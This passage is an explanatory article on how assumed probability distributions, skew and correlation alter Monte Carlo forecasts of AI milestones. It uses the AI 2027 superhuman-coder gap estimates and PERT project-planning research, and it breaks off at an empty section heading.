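# How assumed distributions change forecasts of AI milestones, task lengths and costs when expert estimates are few and skewed

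## From a few expert guesses to a simulated forecast

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when future milestones will arrive, such as the first system that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. They also estimate the length of task a system can finish and what it costs to run. Past data are seldom enough to answer these questions, so forecasters ask experts, often very few of them. Each expert usually gives a range with a central guess inside it. A modeller then turns each range into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value is, and combines the curves by computer. Because each expert supplies only two or three numbers, part of the forecast comes from the modeller's choice of curve, which fixes the probability of every other value.

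### Reading an expert's range

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would take over the coding work of a leading AI company. One step was making an already capable system cheap and fast enough to run in large numbers. Eli Lifland's central estimate for that step was 6.9 months, with a range of 1 to 48 months.

The range is an 80% interval, from the 10th percentile, the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, to the 90th percentile. Lifland thus left a 10% chance of less than one month and a 10% chance of more than four years. The 6.9 is the median, or 50th percentile, with half of the probability on each side. The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability, and it can be far from the median. *Distribution Statistics*, a glossary from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, uses the numbers 2, 4 and 12, which have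 a mean of 6 and a median of 4. The 12 pulls up the mean without changing the median.

Spread is the width of a distribution. Lifland's is wide, with a high end 48 times the low end. Skew is lopsidedness. Lifland's distribution is skewed to the right because the high end is 41 months above the median and the low end is only 6 months below it. The tail is the part far from the centre. Lifland's numbers determine how much probability lies beyond 48 months, but not how far beyond 48 months it extends.

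The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, shows how skew and heavy tails affect the mean in samples of 10,000 random numbers. In a sample from the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, the mean and median are both within about 0.01 of zero. A right-skewed lognormal sample has a median of 0.99 and a mean of 1.68. A sample from the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric but has very heavy tails, has a median near zero and a mean of 3.7, because a few values lie as far out as 89,000. Drawing more numbers would not make that mean more reliable.

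A forecaster should report the median to someone who wants the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Someone budgeting for a thousand tasks needs the mean, because the expected total is a thousand times the mean cost per task.

### The families of curves

Modellers usually pick a distribution family, a type of curve with a few adjustable parameters, and set the parameters to match the expert's numbers.

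The triangular distribution rises in a straight line from a minimum to a most likely value, then falls in a straight line to a maximum. It gives no probability to values outside those limits. The beta distribution also has a limit at each end, but its curve is smooth. GAO's *Appendix X*, part of a cost-estimating guide from the US Government Accountability Office, points out that people being interviewed can seldom supply the beta's shape parameters directly. PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a project-planning method, avoids this problem by using a version of the beta that needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its mean, (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6, gives the most likely value four times the weight of either extreme.

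The lognormal, gamma and Pareto distributions have a lower limit and no upper one, but their tails thin out at different rates. A gamma distribution can describe the total wait for several random events in a row, and its far tail shrinks roughly exponentially, faster than a lognormal's. A lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent positive factors multiply together. The Pareto has the heaviest far tail of the three. Its share of cases above x falls as a fixed power of x, and the exponent is called the tail index. Doubling x cuts that share to a quarter if the index is 2 and to a half if it is 1. At an index of 1 or below, the distribution has no finite mean.

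### The lognormal recipe

Experts who are unsure how long something will take often think in factors, such as six times as long as expected or a sixth as long. Lifland built one interval this way, dividing and multiplying 3 months by six to get 0.5 to 18 months. A lognormal distribution suits this way of thinking because it is symmetric in ratios. It is also convenient because two numbers determine it completely. If a and b are the ends of an 80% interval, three formulas give the rest.

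| Quantity | Formula | For 1 to 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Median | √(a × b) | 6.9 months |
| Sigma, the spread of the logarithm | ln(b/a) / 2.563 | 1.51 |
| Mean | median × exp(sigma² / 2) | about 21.7 months |

The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve lie 2.563 standard deviations apart. Sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so dividing the distance between ln(a) and ln(b) by 2.563 gives sigma.

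The mean in this example is more than three times the median and sits at about the 78th percentile, because the long upper tail pulls it up. That multiple depends only on the ratio b/a. For an interval of 0.5 to 4 months, where the high end is 8 times the low end, the mean is just 1.4 times the median. Under the lognormal, Lifland's range of 1 to 48 months implies a 1% chance of more than 19 years, a figure that nobody asked Lifland about. The most likely value is about 0.7 months, which is below the low end of the interval and far below the median of 6.9 months.

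Lifland reached the range of 1 to 48 months in stages. Past falls in the price of AI suggested that a thirtyfold drop would take roughly 0.35 to 1.5 years. Lifland widened this to 0.2 to 3 years because speed might not improve along with price, and then "a little more for good measure" to 0.1 to 4 years. The median of 6.9 months comes from the formula, not from a separate judgement. A note added in December 2025 acknowledged a mistake in the reasoning about speed and cost. Correct reasoning would have given 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another, both inside the interval and above its median.

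A distribution set by two numbers may also fail to match an expert's full estimate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates, gave 18.3 months for one step, with an interval of 1.7 to 58 months. The lognormal with that interval has a median of 9.9 months, so a modeller who keeps the interval has to give up the forecasters' central figure or use a family of distributions with a third parameter.

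### The same numbers under other readings

A three-point estimate consists of a low, a central and a high value, but programs differ in how they define the low and high values. GoldSim, a simulation program, lets users choose with a checkbox whether they are absolute limits or the 10th and 90th percentiles, according to its *Triangular Distribution* help page. The documentation of Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, defines "1 to 48" as a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between those values, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic use an 80% interval. These conventions give quite different distributions when applied to Lifland's figures.

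| Reading of 1, 6.9 and 48 months | Median | Mean | Chance of more than 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 1 and 48 as an 80% interval | 6.9 | 21.7 | 10% |
| Lognormal, 1 and 48 as a 90% interval | 6.9 | 13.8 | 5% |
| Triangular: minimum, most likely, maximum | 16.9 | 18.6 | none |
| PERT beta: minimum, most likely, maximum | about 11 | 12.8 | none |

Treating 6.9 months as the most likely value causes most of the change in the median. The triangular distribution then puts 87% of its probability above 6.9 months, whereas the expert put half there. The change in the mean depends instead on how much probability lies near and beyond 48 months.

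Treating the ends of a range as hard limits is risky. Expert ranges cover only 60 to 85 percent of possible outcomes, according to GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, and cost estimators sometimes widen them to compensate.

### Monte Carlo simulation

A forecast usually combines several uncertain inputs, and no simple rule gives the percentiles of their total. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but medians and most likely values generally do not add up this way. Monte Carlo simulation estimates the percentiles by repeated random sampling. A computer draws one value at random from each input distribution, calculates the result and stores it. After 5,000 runs, it sorts the results. The 500th smallest is the 10th percentile of the forecast, and the 2,500th is the median.

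GAO illustrates the method with a programme to buy 32 unmanned aircraft. Each aircraft has seven cost items, each with a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion for the fleet. In the simulation, the median cost is $2.61 billion, and the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less is about 15 percent. An 80 percent chance of staying within budget requires $2.79 billion.

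Software's most likely cost is $35.5 million per aircraft, with a range of $32.3 million to $52.5 million. If each item's cost follows a triangular distribution, software's mean cost is $40.1 million, and software accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the difference between the sum of the means and the sum of the most likely values. GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* explains that because such right-skewed inputs are common in cost estimates, the total also tends towards a lognormal shape, with a mean above its median.

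Random drawing adds a little noise to the forecast. In a set of comparisons in May 2025, Lifland used 5,000 runs for each and treated differences of a month or two in the medians as imprecise. More runs reduce this noise but don't correct a poor guess or an ill-fitting curve, because every run uses the same guess and curve.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps forecast

The 1-to-48-month guess is part of a larger forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic call "benchmarks and gaps". They published it in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. They define this as a system that lets a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

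The forecast starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks and counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI system at the time scored about 0.6. They fitted a growth curve to past scores, then adjusted the result by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval for the saturation date ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

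A system that saturates RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder, and the forecast splits the shortfall into seven gaps. The system must learn to

- complete projects that take a person about a month,
- work in codebases of hundreds of thousands of lines,
- manage without ready-made tests and detailed instructions,
- handle several interacting projects at once,
- do the specific work of AI companies, and
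- do all of this cheaply and fast enough to run in large numbers.

The seventh gap allows for anything the list leaves out. Each gap ends in a milestone strictly harder than the one before it, so the forecasters can add the months together.

Six of the seven gaps have lognormal distributions built from 80% intervals. The simulation calculates the other, the first gap, from the length of task required, the length of task a system can manage at saturation, and the time it takes that length to double. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that if one ability proves hard to reach, the others probably will too, so they gave the draws for the gaps a correlation of 0.7. Long gaps therefore tend to occur in the same run, which spreads the total more widely than independent draws would.

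The sum is in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation converts it into calendar time, with research speeding up as AI systems help with it and slowing when investment and staff can no longer grow as fast. It then subtracts a few months because companies' in-house models are stronger than the ones they have released.

Very few people stand behind these inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave an interval for every gap, and FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two professional forecasters. The opinions are not fully separate either. Jurkovic took over Lifland's reasoning for the codebase gap entirely and largely agreed with it on cost and speed. Even so, the results differ by years:

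| Forecaster | Median arrival | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |

All three forecasts are strongly right-skewed. Lifland's median is about three years after the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is more than two decades after the median.

AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced this model in December 2025 with the one described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model also uses Monte Carlo simulation, and the group still calls many of its parameters "intuitive guesses". In a 2026 revision, the group added two more ways of estimating when coding becomes fully automated, and each forecaster now assigns weights to the three methods. The older forecast is still a useful example because Lifland and Jurkovic published the interval for every gap and named who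 guessed it.

Analysts disagree about how much the assumed distributions matter. Some think the choice hardly matters, because interviews yield such rough numbers that any common family with a sensible range will do. GAO takes this view in an appendix, calling the usual families "generally sufficient" given the quality of the information. Others think skew and tails decide the result, because a few wide, lopsided inputs can dominate a total and the expert's numbers barely constrain the tails of those inputs. A third group expects changes to the model's structure, meaning the steps it includes and the way progress feeds back on itself, to outweigh any change of input distribution. For example, when the AI Futures Project revised its forecast, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, which it attributes mainly to a new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research.

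## The view that the choice of distribution hardly matters

Most of the evidence for this view comes from project planning, where the same problem arose decades before anyone forecast AI milestones by simulation. A planner collects a low, a likely and a high estimate of how long each activity will take, fits a distribution to each set of estimates, and works out when the project will finish. Several researchers compared families of distributions and concluded that the choice of family made little difference, and that planners should focus on getting better estimates.

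### PERT and its beta curve

The US Navy began developing PERT in January 1958 for its Fleet Ballistic Missile programme, which built the Polaris missile. The plan might contain 5,000 events, and much of the work was new, so records of earlier projects were little help. The PERT team instead asked engineers for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time for each activity.

In the U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task* (1958), the team set the standard deviation of each activity's duration at one-sixth of the distance between the optimistic and pessimistic times, a rough rule for curves with a single peak. It needed a specific curve to calculate the mean and chose the beta distribution, a choice "dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking". Finding the exact mean required solving a cubic equation for every activity, so the team used an approximation that gives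 the most likely time four times the weight of either extreme. The approximation is off by about 4% of the range when the most likely time equals the optimistic one, and by about 1% or less in the other four cases the team tabulated.

The team tolerated such rough treatment because the date of a late event in a project is a sum of many activity times. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution even when the quantities are skewed, so only the mean and spread of each activity time matter much for such a date. The team made an exception for events in the immediate future, whose dates are sums of very few activity times. It also planned to make the weight on the most likely time adjustable in the computer program, so that anyone could rerun the plan with another weight and see how far the dates moved.

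*Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) brought PERT to a wider audience, and readers kept asking where its distribution had come from. Clark, a co-author, replied in a letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (1962), and called this the question analysts asked most often. The 1958 work offers a modest defence of the choice. The Navy team used the beta distribution to get a mean and a spread from three numbers, and never presented it as a finding about how long engineering work takes.

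Perry and Greig (1975), in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT*, objected that there was no prior reason to expect a beta distribution, and they offered formulas that depend much less on the choice of distribution family. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* separates three sources of error in a single activity: the beta itself, the shortcut formulas, and the imprecise times that people supply. Better mathematics can reduce the error from the formulas, but reducing the error in the times requires better knowledge of the work.

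PERT handled the extremes poorly from the start. The Navy team told engineers that the pessimistic time was one that might be needed in one out of a hundred similar activities, and that they should ignore "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes. The formula then treated that value as the absolute end of the curve. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* replaces the extremes with three points that people can judge more reliably. Given accurate inputs, its formulas recover the mean and variance of a beta distribution several orders of magnitude more accurately than PERT's do. Much of that gain comes from asking experts for better points, which is the kind of improvement this view recommends.

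### Swapping the curve

In 2016 the construction researchers Hajdu and Bokor tested whether the choice of distribution matters. They simulated several hypothetical projects and some case studies with four families: PERT's beta, the triangular, the lognormal and the uniform, which gives every value between two limits the same probability. Each simulation used one family for every activity, to make any difference between families as clear as possible. In every project, inaccuracies in the three-point estimates affected the results more than the choice of family did, and Hajdu and Bokor advised planners to stop spending time and money on choosing one. *The Effect of Input Distribution Skewness on the Output Distribution* (Visser, 2020) summarises an earlier comparison of the uniform, triangular and beta, in which the results differed between families by less than the effect of a 10% change in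 the estimates. Similarly, in AI surveys, the choice of curve fitted to each respondent's dates barely changes the combined answer.

Those studies started from guesses, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues (2024), in *Choice of Probability Distributions for Activity Durations in Project Networks*, examined what planners gain when they have some data. They generated 3,264 artificial project networks and used very large simulations to find the true distribution of each project's duration. They then fitted normal, beta, triangular and lognormal curves to a limited sample of durations for each activity and measured how close each family came to the true distribution. The best family depended heavily on the sample size. With fewer than 50 observations per activity, carefully selecting the best-fitting family gained little over using a normal curve for every activity.

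AI forecasters have no observations of how long it takes to cross a gap that no system has crossed. If 40 measured durations cannot identify a useful family of distributions, three guessed numbers cannot either. The result doesn't justify using a normal curve, though, because the normal curves in that study took their mean and spread from real durations. The lognormal built from Lifland's range of 1 to 48 months has a mean of 21.7 months and a standard deviation of about 64 months. A normal curve with the same mean and spread would give the step a more than one-in-three chance of taking a negative amount of time.

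Comparisons of four families cannot rule out that a fifth would behave differently. Roos and den Hertog (2021), in *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, addressed this by considering every possible curve with a given range and mean. Their method uses the fact that a curve's shape affects a project's average duration only in some cases. If all activities follow one another in a single chain, the average total is the sum of the averages, whatever the shapes. Shape matters when chains run in parallel, because the project has to wait for the slowest. If two independent parallel activities each take 9 or 11 weeks with equal probability, each averages 10 weeks, but the later of the two to finish averages 10.5.

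For a given range and mean, the best case for a project is therefore no variation, and the worst case puts all the probability at the two ends of the range. PERT's answer equals the best case because PERT adds up the averages along one chain and ignores the others. Roos and den Hertog calculated both cases for 480 projects of 30 activities from a public library of scheduling problems, letting each activity run from 95% to 115% of its mean. The average difference between the best and worst cases never exceeded 2%, even among the projects with the most competing chains. When they also fixed the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean), the worst case was less than 1% above PERT's answer on average and always less than 3% above it. Widening the range to 85% to 145% increased the gap roughly in proportion. The gap was larger in some projects with 90 or 120 activities, but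 the average remained fairly small.

### Why long sums lose their shape

These results follow mostly from the central limit theorem. If 25 independent activities in a row each average 4 weeks with a standard deviation of 2 weeks, the total averages 100 weeks with a standard deviation of only 10 weeks. This is because the variances of independent quantities add, and overruns in some activities are often offset by early finishes in others. The standard deviation falls from 50% of the mean for one activity to 10% for the total.

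Adding independent quantities also reduces skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetric curve and positive for a right-skewed one. The sum of n independent quantities with the same distribution has the skewness of a single one divided by √n. A triangular distribution has a skewness of at most about 0.57, so the sum of 25 independent, identical ones has a skewness of at most about 0.11, and its distribution is hard to tell from a normal curve. Any other family with the same mean and spread, and a similarly mild skew, would give nearly the same distribution for the total.

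Averaging does not reduce an error that all the estimates share. If every activity takes 30% longer than its estimate, so does the project. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, modelled this by multiplying every activity time in a project by one shared random factor, which might represent an optimistic planner or a slow organisation. If activity times are independent, as PERT assumes, the relative spread of a chain's total duration shrinks towards zero as the chain grows, but with the shared factor it shrinks only towards the relative spread of that factor.

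They compared the two approaches on completed projects and used lognormal curves for both, so the choice of family could not explain any difference. In a group of nine projects, eight would have missed a due date that PERT's method gave them a 90% chance of meeting. Trietsch and Baker trace this mainly to estimates that were consistently too optimistic. In a group of five, three finished below the 1st or above the 99th percentile of their forecasts, and there assuming independence was the bigger problem. These results are good evidence that poor estimates and ignored dependence can ruin a forecast whatever the curve, but they don't show that the choice of curve doesn't matter. Trietsch and Baker themselves reject the beta because most real activity times vary more than it can represent.

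### Two tests on the AI 2027 forecast

The cost-and-speed step in the AI 2027 forecast shows how much can depend on the question an expert answered. If a forecaster misreads 1, 6.9 and 48 months as the minimum, most likely value and maximum, the median rises from 6.9 months to about 17 with a triangular distribution or 11 with a PERT distribution. Reading them correctly as percentiles gives a median of 6.9 months with any distribution family flexible enough to match all three. Using the original PERT definition, which treats the low and high estimates as one-in-a-hundred values, would cause a different error. The lognormal would keep its median of 6.9 months, but its mean would fall from 21.7 months to 9.8.

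So misreading the numbers can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong distribution family for numbers read correctly, at least for the median. But the effect of the misreading also depends on the family. When the program treats the numbers as limits, the triangular and PERT medians differ by six months, nearly as long as Lifland estimated the whole step would take.

The second test compares the forecasters. Lifland and Jurkovic ran the same simulation with three sets of estimates. The table covers the six gaps that have lognormal distributions and leaves out the time-horizon gap. All figures are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, except those in the last row.

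| Median estimate for each gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the six medians** | **about 25** | **about 17** | **about 62** |
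| Median arrival of a superhuman coder | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the median of a total equals the sum of the medians only in special cases, such as when all the gaps rise and fall together. Still, their order matches that of the forecasts, and the earliest and latest medians differ by five years even though the distribution family is the same. The comparison between Lifland and FutureSearch is cleaner because both used the same distribution for the date at which AI saturates the RE-Bench tasks. FutureSearch's estimate for the time-horizon gap was shorter, at 12.7 months against 18, which suggests that its later date comes from the other six gaps. Jurkovic also expected AI to saturate RE-Bench sooner than Lifland did, so the one-year difference between their forecasts has more than one cause.

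The forecasters' reasons for their estimates are about AI rather than the shape of a distribution. Lifland treated the move to large codebases as about two doublings in difficulty, at three months each, then halved the result because code size would double faster if nothing else about the tasks were getting harder. FutureSearch's forecasters thought this aggressive. They noted that a system might have to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes, and that developers might need to generate training data that complex, which could be very hard. Measuring AI systems on large codebases could settle much of this disagreement, but curve-fitting could not.

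Some errors come from the arithmetic behind a guess. For work without ready-made feedback, Lifland multiplied a range of 1 to 18 months by a factor of 2 to 10 and a remaining share of 10% to 50%. The language model o3-mini put the product at 0.8 to 45 months, and Lifland accepted this as roughly right. If the three ranges are independent lognormal 80% intervals, their product runs from about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median near 4 months instead of 6. Checking the multiplication takes a few minutes and lowers the high end by a year and a half.

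The same table contains a counterexample. The simulation fitted lognormals to FutureSearch's intervals and ignored its medians, several of which are well above those of the fitted lognormals. Over all six gaps, the fitted medians add up to about 46 months, compared with 62 for FutureSearch's own. The choice of a lognormal therefore removed about 16 months from FutureSearch's estimates, which is more than two-fifths of the difference between its total and Lifland's.

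### How far the planning evidence reaches

The activities in the planning studies have narrower relative ranges than Lifland's six gaps. The wider range that Roos and den Hertog tried has a high end 1.7 times its low end, and in a 14-activity project that Visser simulated, no activity's maximum is more than three times its minimum. Lifland's gaps have high ends between 8 and 56 times their low ends. The ratio is 36 for codebases and 48 for cost and speed.

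The PERT mean lies one-third of the way from the most likely time to the midpoint of the range. In its own sensitivity test, the Navy team considered whether one-tenth, one-quarter or one-half might be better. For an activity with times of 4, 6 and 12 weeks, going from one-tenth to one-half raises the mean from 6.2 weeks to 7. For times of 1, 6.9 and 48 months, it raises the mean from 8.7 months to 15.7. The same arbitrary choice changes the estimate by less than a week in the first case and nearly doubles it in the second.

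Roos and den Hertog give a small example with five activities, each averaging 1 unit of time and ranging from 0 to 2. Even with the variance known, the expected duration of the project can be anywhere from 3.07 to 3.68, a difference of about 20%. They chose the example for illustration and call deviations this large unrealistic. Lifland's high value for cost and speed is seven times the median.

Averaging is also much less effective in the AI 2027 forecast, which has only seven gaps of very unequal size. A lognormal with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months has a skewness of about 35, against at most 0.57 for a triangular curve, and a sum of 25 independent copies would still have a skewness of 7. If Lifland's six lognormal gaps were independent, the gaps for working without feedback and for cost and speed would together supply almost nine-tenths of the variance of their total. The model's correlated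 draws weaken averaging further, because a long gap is seldom offset by a short one.

The planning studies that compare the widest range of distribution families assume the mean is known. Roos and den Hertog fix it for every activity, and Visser matched ten families on both mean and standard deviation. If the means of the AI 2027 gaps were also known, the choice of family wouldn't affect the average total number of months, because the gaps form a single chain. But experts who give percentiles haven't given a mean. If we know only that a duration has a 10th percentile of 1 month, a median of 6.9 and a 90th percentile of 48, its mean could be as low as 8 months and has no upper limit, because the percentiles don't restrict how long the slowest tenth of cases might take.

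Distributions that give similar averages can still differ at the high percentiles. In Visser's project, the ten families gave average durations between 43.6 and 43.8 time units, but the 95th percentile ranged from 1.6% below the triangular result (Weibull) to 4.8% above it (Pareto). Visser also cites a 12-activity project in which the 90th percentile varied by as much as 10% between the triangular, uniform, normal and lognormal distributions. Differences of this size may not matter to a builder, but they arose even with narrow ranges for the activities, and they are many times larger than the differences in the averages.

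The choice of distribution affects even the median unless the expert has supplied it. Lifland supplied only the interval, and a gamma distribution with the same 10th and 90th percentiles has a median of about 11.4 months and a mean of about 19. In this case, changing the distribution family moves the median about as far as using the three numbers as limits in PERT.

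## The view that skew and spread decide the forecast

A modeller who knows the expert's median can reject the gamma curve that misses it, but even matching all three of the expert's numbers doesn't establish how long the slowest cases take. Forecasters who stress skew and spread start from this point and add that skewed inputs combine in ways the central estimates don't show, and that real tasks vary much more than PERT's curve allows.

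### Three percentiles and an open tail

The log-logistic distribution resembles the lognormal, but the logarithm of the variable follows a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped with somewhat fatter tails than the normal. If m is the median and k controls the spread, the chance of exceeding x is 1 / (1 + (x/m)^k). Fitting Lifland's interval of 1 to 48 months for the cost-and-speed step gives k = 2 ln 9 / ln 48, or about 1.135. The lognormal and the log-logistic then agree exactly on everything Lifland estimated.

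| Months for the cost-and-speed step | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| 25th percentile | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Median | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 75th percentile | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| 90th percentile | 48 | 48 |
| 95th percentile | 83 | 93 |
| 99th percentile | 233 | 397 |
| Mean | 21.7 | 52.5 |

The difference in the means comes almost entirely from the slowest tenth of cases. Outcomes below 48 months contribute 8.9 months to the lognormal mean and 8.7 to the log-logistic mean, while outcomes above 48 months contribute 12.8 and 43.8. The slowest tenth averages nearly 11 years under the lognormal and more than 36 under the log-logistic.

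The log-logistic has a Pareto tail with index k, and its mean becomes infinite when k falls to 1. This happens when the high end of the 80% interval is 81 times the low end. Lifland's widest interval, 0.8 to 45 months for working without ready-made feedback, has a ratio of 56. Stretching it to 0.6 to 49 months would make the mean infinite, and most experts probably wouldn't argue for or against a change that small.

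A modeller could ask Lifland for a 99th percentile, but the estimate would have to be precise enough to tell 19 years from 33. Capping the outcomes is easier. If the modeller counts anything over 25 years as 25 years, the two means become 20.0 and 21.7 months. The choice between these curves therefore matters for an uncapped average, but it does not change the median of this step and barely changes any percentile up to the 90th.

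### Adding up skewed gaps

The same arithmetic applies to each of the six gaps for which Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormals. These are Lifland's figures, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | 80% interval | Median | Lognormal mean | Log-logistic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | 0.5 to 18 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 0.8 to 45 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 67.1 |
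| Several interacting projects | 0.5 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 0.5 to 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Cost and speed | 1 to 48 | 6.9 | 21.7 | 52.5 |
| Anything else | 1 to 30 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| **Sum** | | **about 25** | **about 68** | **about 159** |

The means add up whatever the correlation between the gaps, but the medians usually don't. Suppose that two gaps each last 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, and their median is 10. A short gap cannot make up for a long one, because a one-month gap saves only two months against the median, while a nine-month gap adds six. With several skewed gaps, at least one is likely to be long, and one is enough to push the total past the sum of the medians.

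If the steps are perfectly correlated, both take 1 month, both take 3, or both take 9. The possible totals are 2, 6 and 18, and the median is 6 again. Under perfect correlation, every percentile of the total equals the sum of the matching percentiles of the parts.

Lifland and Jurkovic's correlation of 0.7 lies between these cases. A simulation of Lifland's six gaps alone, with the correlation applied to their logarithms, gives roughly the totals below after enough runs.

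| Correlation between gaps | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean | Chance of 12 months or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 44 | 130 | 68 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 30 | 150 | 68 | 22% |
| Perfect | 4 | 25 | 151 | 68 | 30% |

Correlation lowers the median and widens the range, mostly at the fast end. It changes the chance of crossing all six gaps within a year by a factor of seven or more, even though every row uses the same intervals and distribution family. The AI 2027 forecast attracted attention largely because of the probability it gave to very early dates, and that probability depends heavily on a correlation that nobody had measured. These totals are not calendar time, so a 14-month difference here does not move the arrival date by 14 months.

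The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist by training, raised this problem in passing in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Titotal examined the model mainly through its central estimates, and added Lifland's six medians to get 24.5 months. In a later note in the critique, titotal warned that this was an approximation because the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians, and urged the forecasters to look into the effect. If the gaps are independent, the warning is right and the true median is about 44 months. With the correlation that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the sum of the medians is about 6 months, or a fifth, too low.

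Narrower intervals would also lower the median of the total, even if no expert changed a central estimate. Halving sigma for every gap would narrow the interval for cost and speed from 1–48 months to 2.6–18.2 months. With the correlation still at 0.7, the median of the six-gap total would fall from 30 months to 26, and the mean from 68 to about 32. Spread therefore affects the mean much more than the median. Replacing Lifland's central estimates with FutureSearch's would move the median much further than halving sigma would.

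The Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, which Trietsch and Baker use, estimates the distribution of a sum of lognormals without simulation. It adds their means and variances, then treats the total as a lognormal with that mean and variance. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, and μ and σ those of the quantity itself, then s² = ln(1 + σ²/μ²) and m = ln μ − s²/2. For six independent gaps, the total has a mean of 68 months and a standard deviation of about 100, which gives a lognormal with a median of 38 months, compared with a simulated median of 44. The approximation matches the mean and variance exactly, but so much of the variance comes from rare, very long runs that the fitted curve is too wide in the middle. It works much better for the milder spreads of ordinary projects.

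### How widely real tasks vary

The argument so far assumes that Lifland's wide intervals are realistic. Sceptics could reply that experts exaggerate the spread, and that real work is closer to the narrow triangular distributions of the planning studies. Records of completed projects provide some evidence on this. Researchers usually compare spreads by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A task that averages 10 days with a standard deviation of 10 days has a coefficient of 1.

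In *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) tested whether activity times from real projects fit a lognormal distribution. They divided each activity's actual duration by its estimate and took the logarithm of the ratio. If durations are lognormal, these logarithms should follow a normal distribution, so the researchers plotted the sorted logarithms against the values expected from a normal sample and checked for a straight line.

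The raw data from one residential construction project failed this test, because their correlation with a straight line was 0.958 and a sample of that size needed at least 0.987. Many points were exactly zero, meaning the reported time equalled the estimate. Trietsch and colleagues attributed this cluster to the Parkinson effect, in which people who finish early report that they finished on time. After they removed those points and adjusted for rounding, the correlation rose to about 0.995. A correction made after a failed test deserves some suspicion, but a spike at exactly the estimated time is hard to explain in any other way. Other researchers had also found lognormal durations in data without such a spike.

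The lognormal was statistically plausible in all of their tests. The lowest coefficient of variation was about 0.37, the median about 1, and the highest above 2. For a lognormal, each coefficient corresponds to a ratio between the ends of an 80% interval:

- A coefficient of 0.37 means that the high end is 2.5 times the low end.
- At 1, the high end is about 8 times the low end.
- At 2, it is about 26 times the low end.

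The typical activity in these records therefore varied about as much as Lifland's narrowest gap, the 0.5 to 4 months for handling several projects at once. Lifland's four widest gaps have coefficients between 2.2 and 3.3, around or beyond the top of the recorded range. Such wide spreads may be reasonable for work nobody has done before. The records cannot show whether 3.3 is too wide, because they come from organisations doing kinds of work they already understood.

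Trietsch and Baker report that the PERT beta gives a good approximation only up to a coefficient of variation of 0.66, and that 80% of the cases exceeded this limit. The triangular distribution has a similar limit of 0.71 if durations cannot be negative. A planner who moves from a bounded curve to a lognormal fitted to typical records changes the spread as well as the shape. Several of the planning studies' comparisons did not cover such a change.

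Trietsch and colleagues also found that activity times are usually correlated. This supports Lifland and Jurkovic's decision to link their gaps, but a finding about construction and similar work doesn't help determine whether 0.7 is the right correlation.

### Giving late finishes more weight

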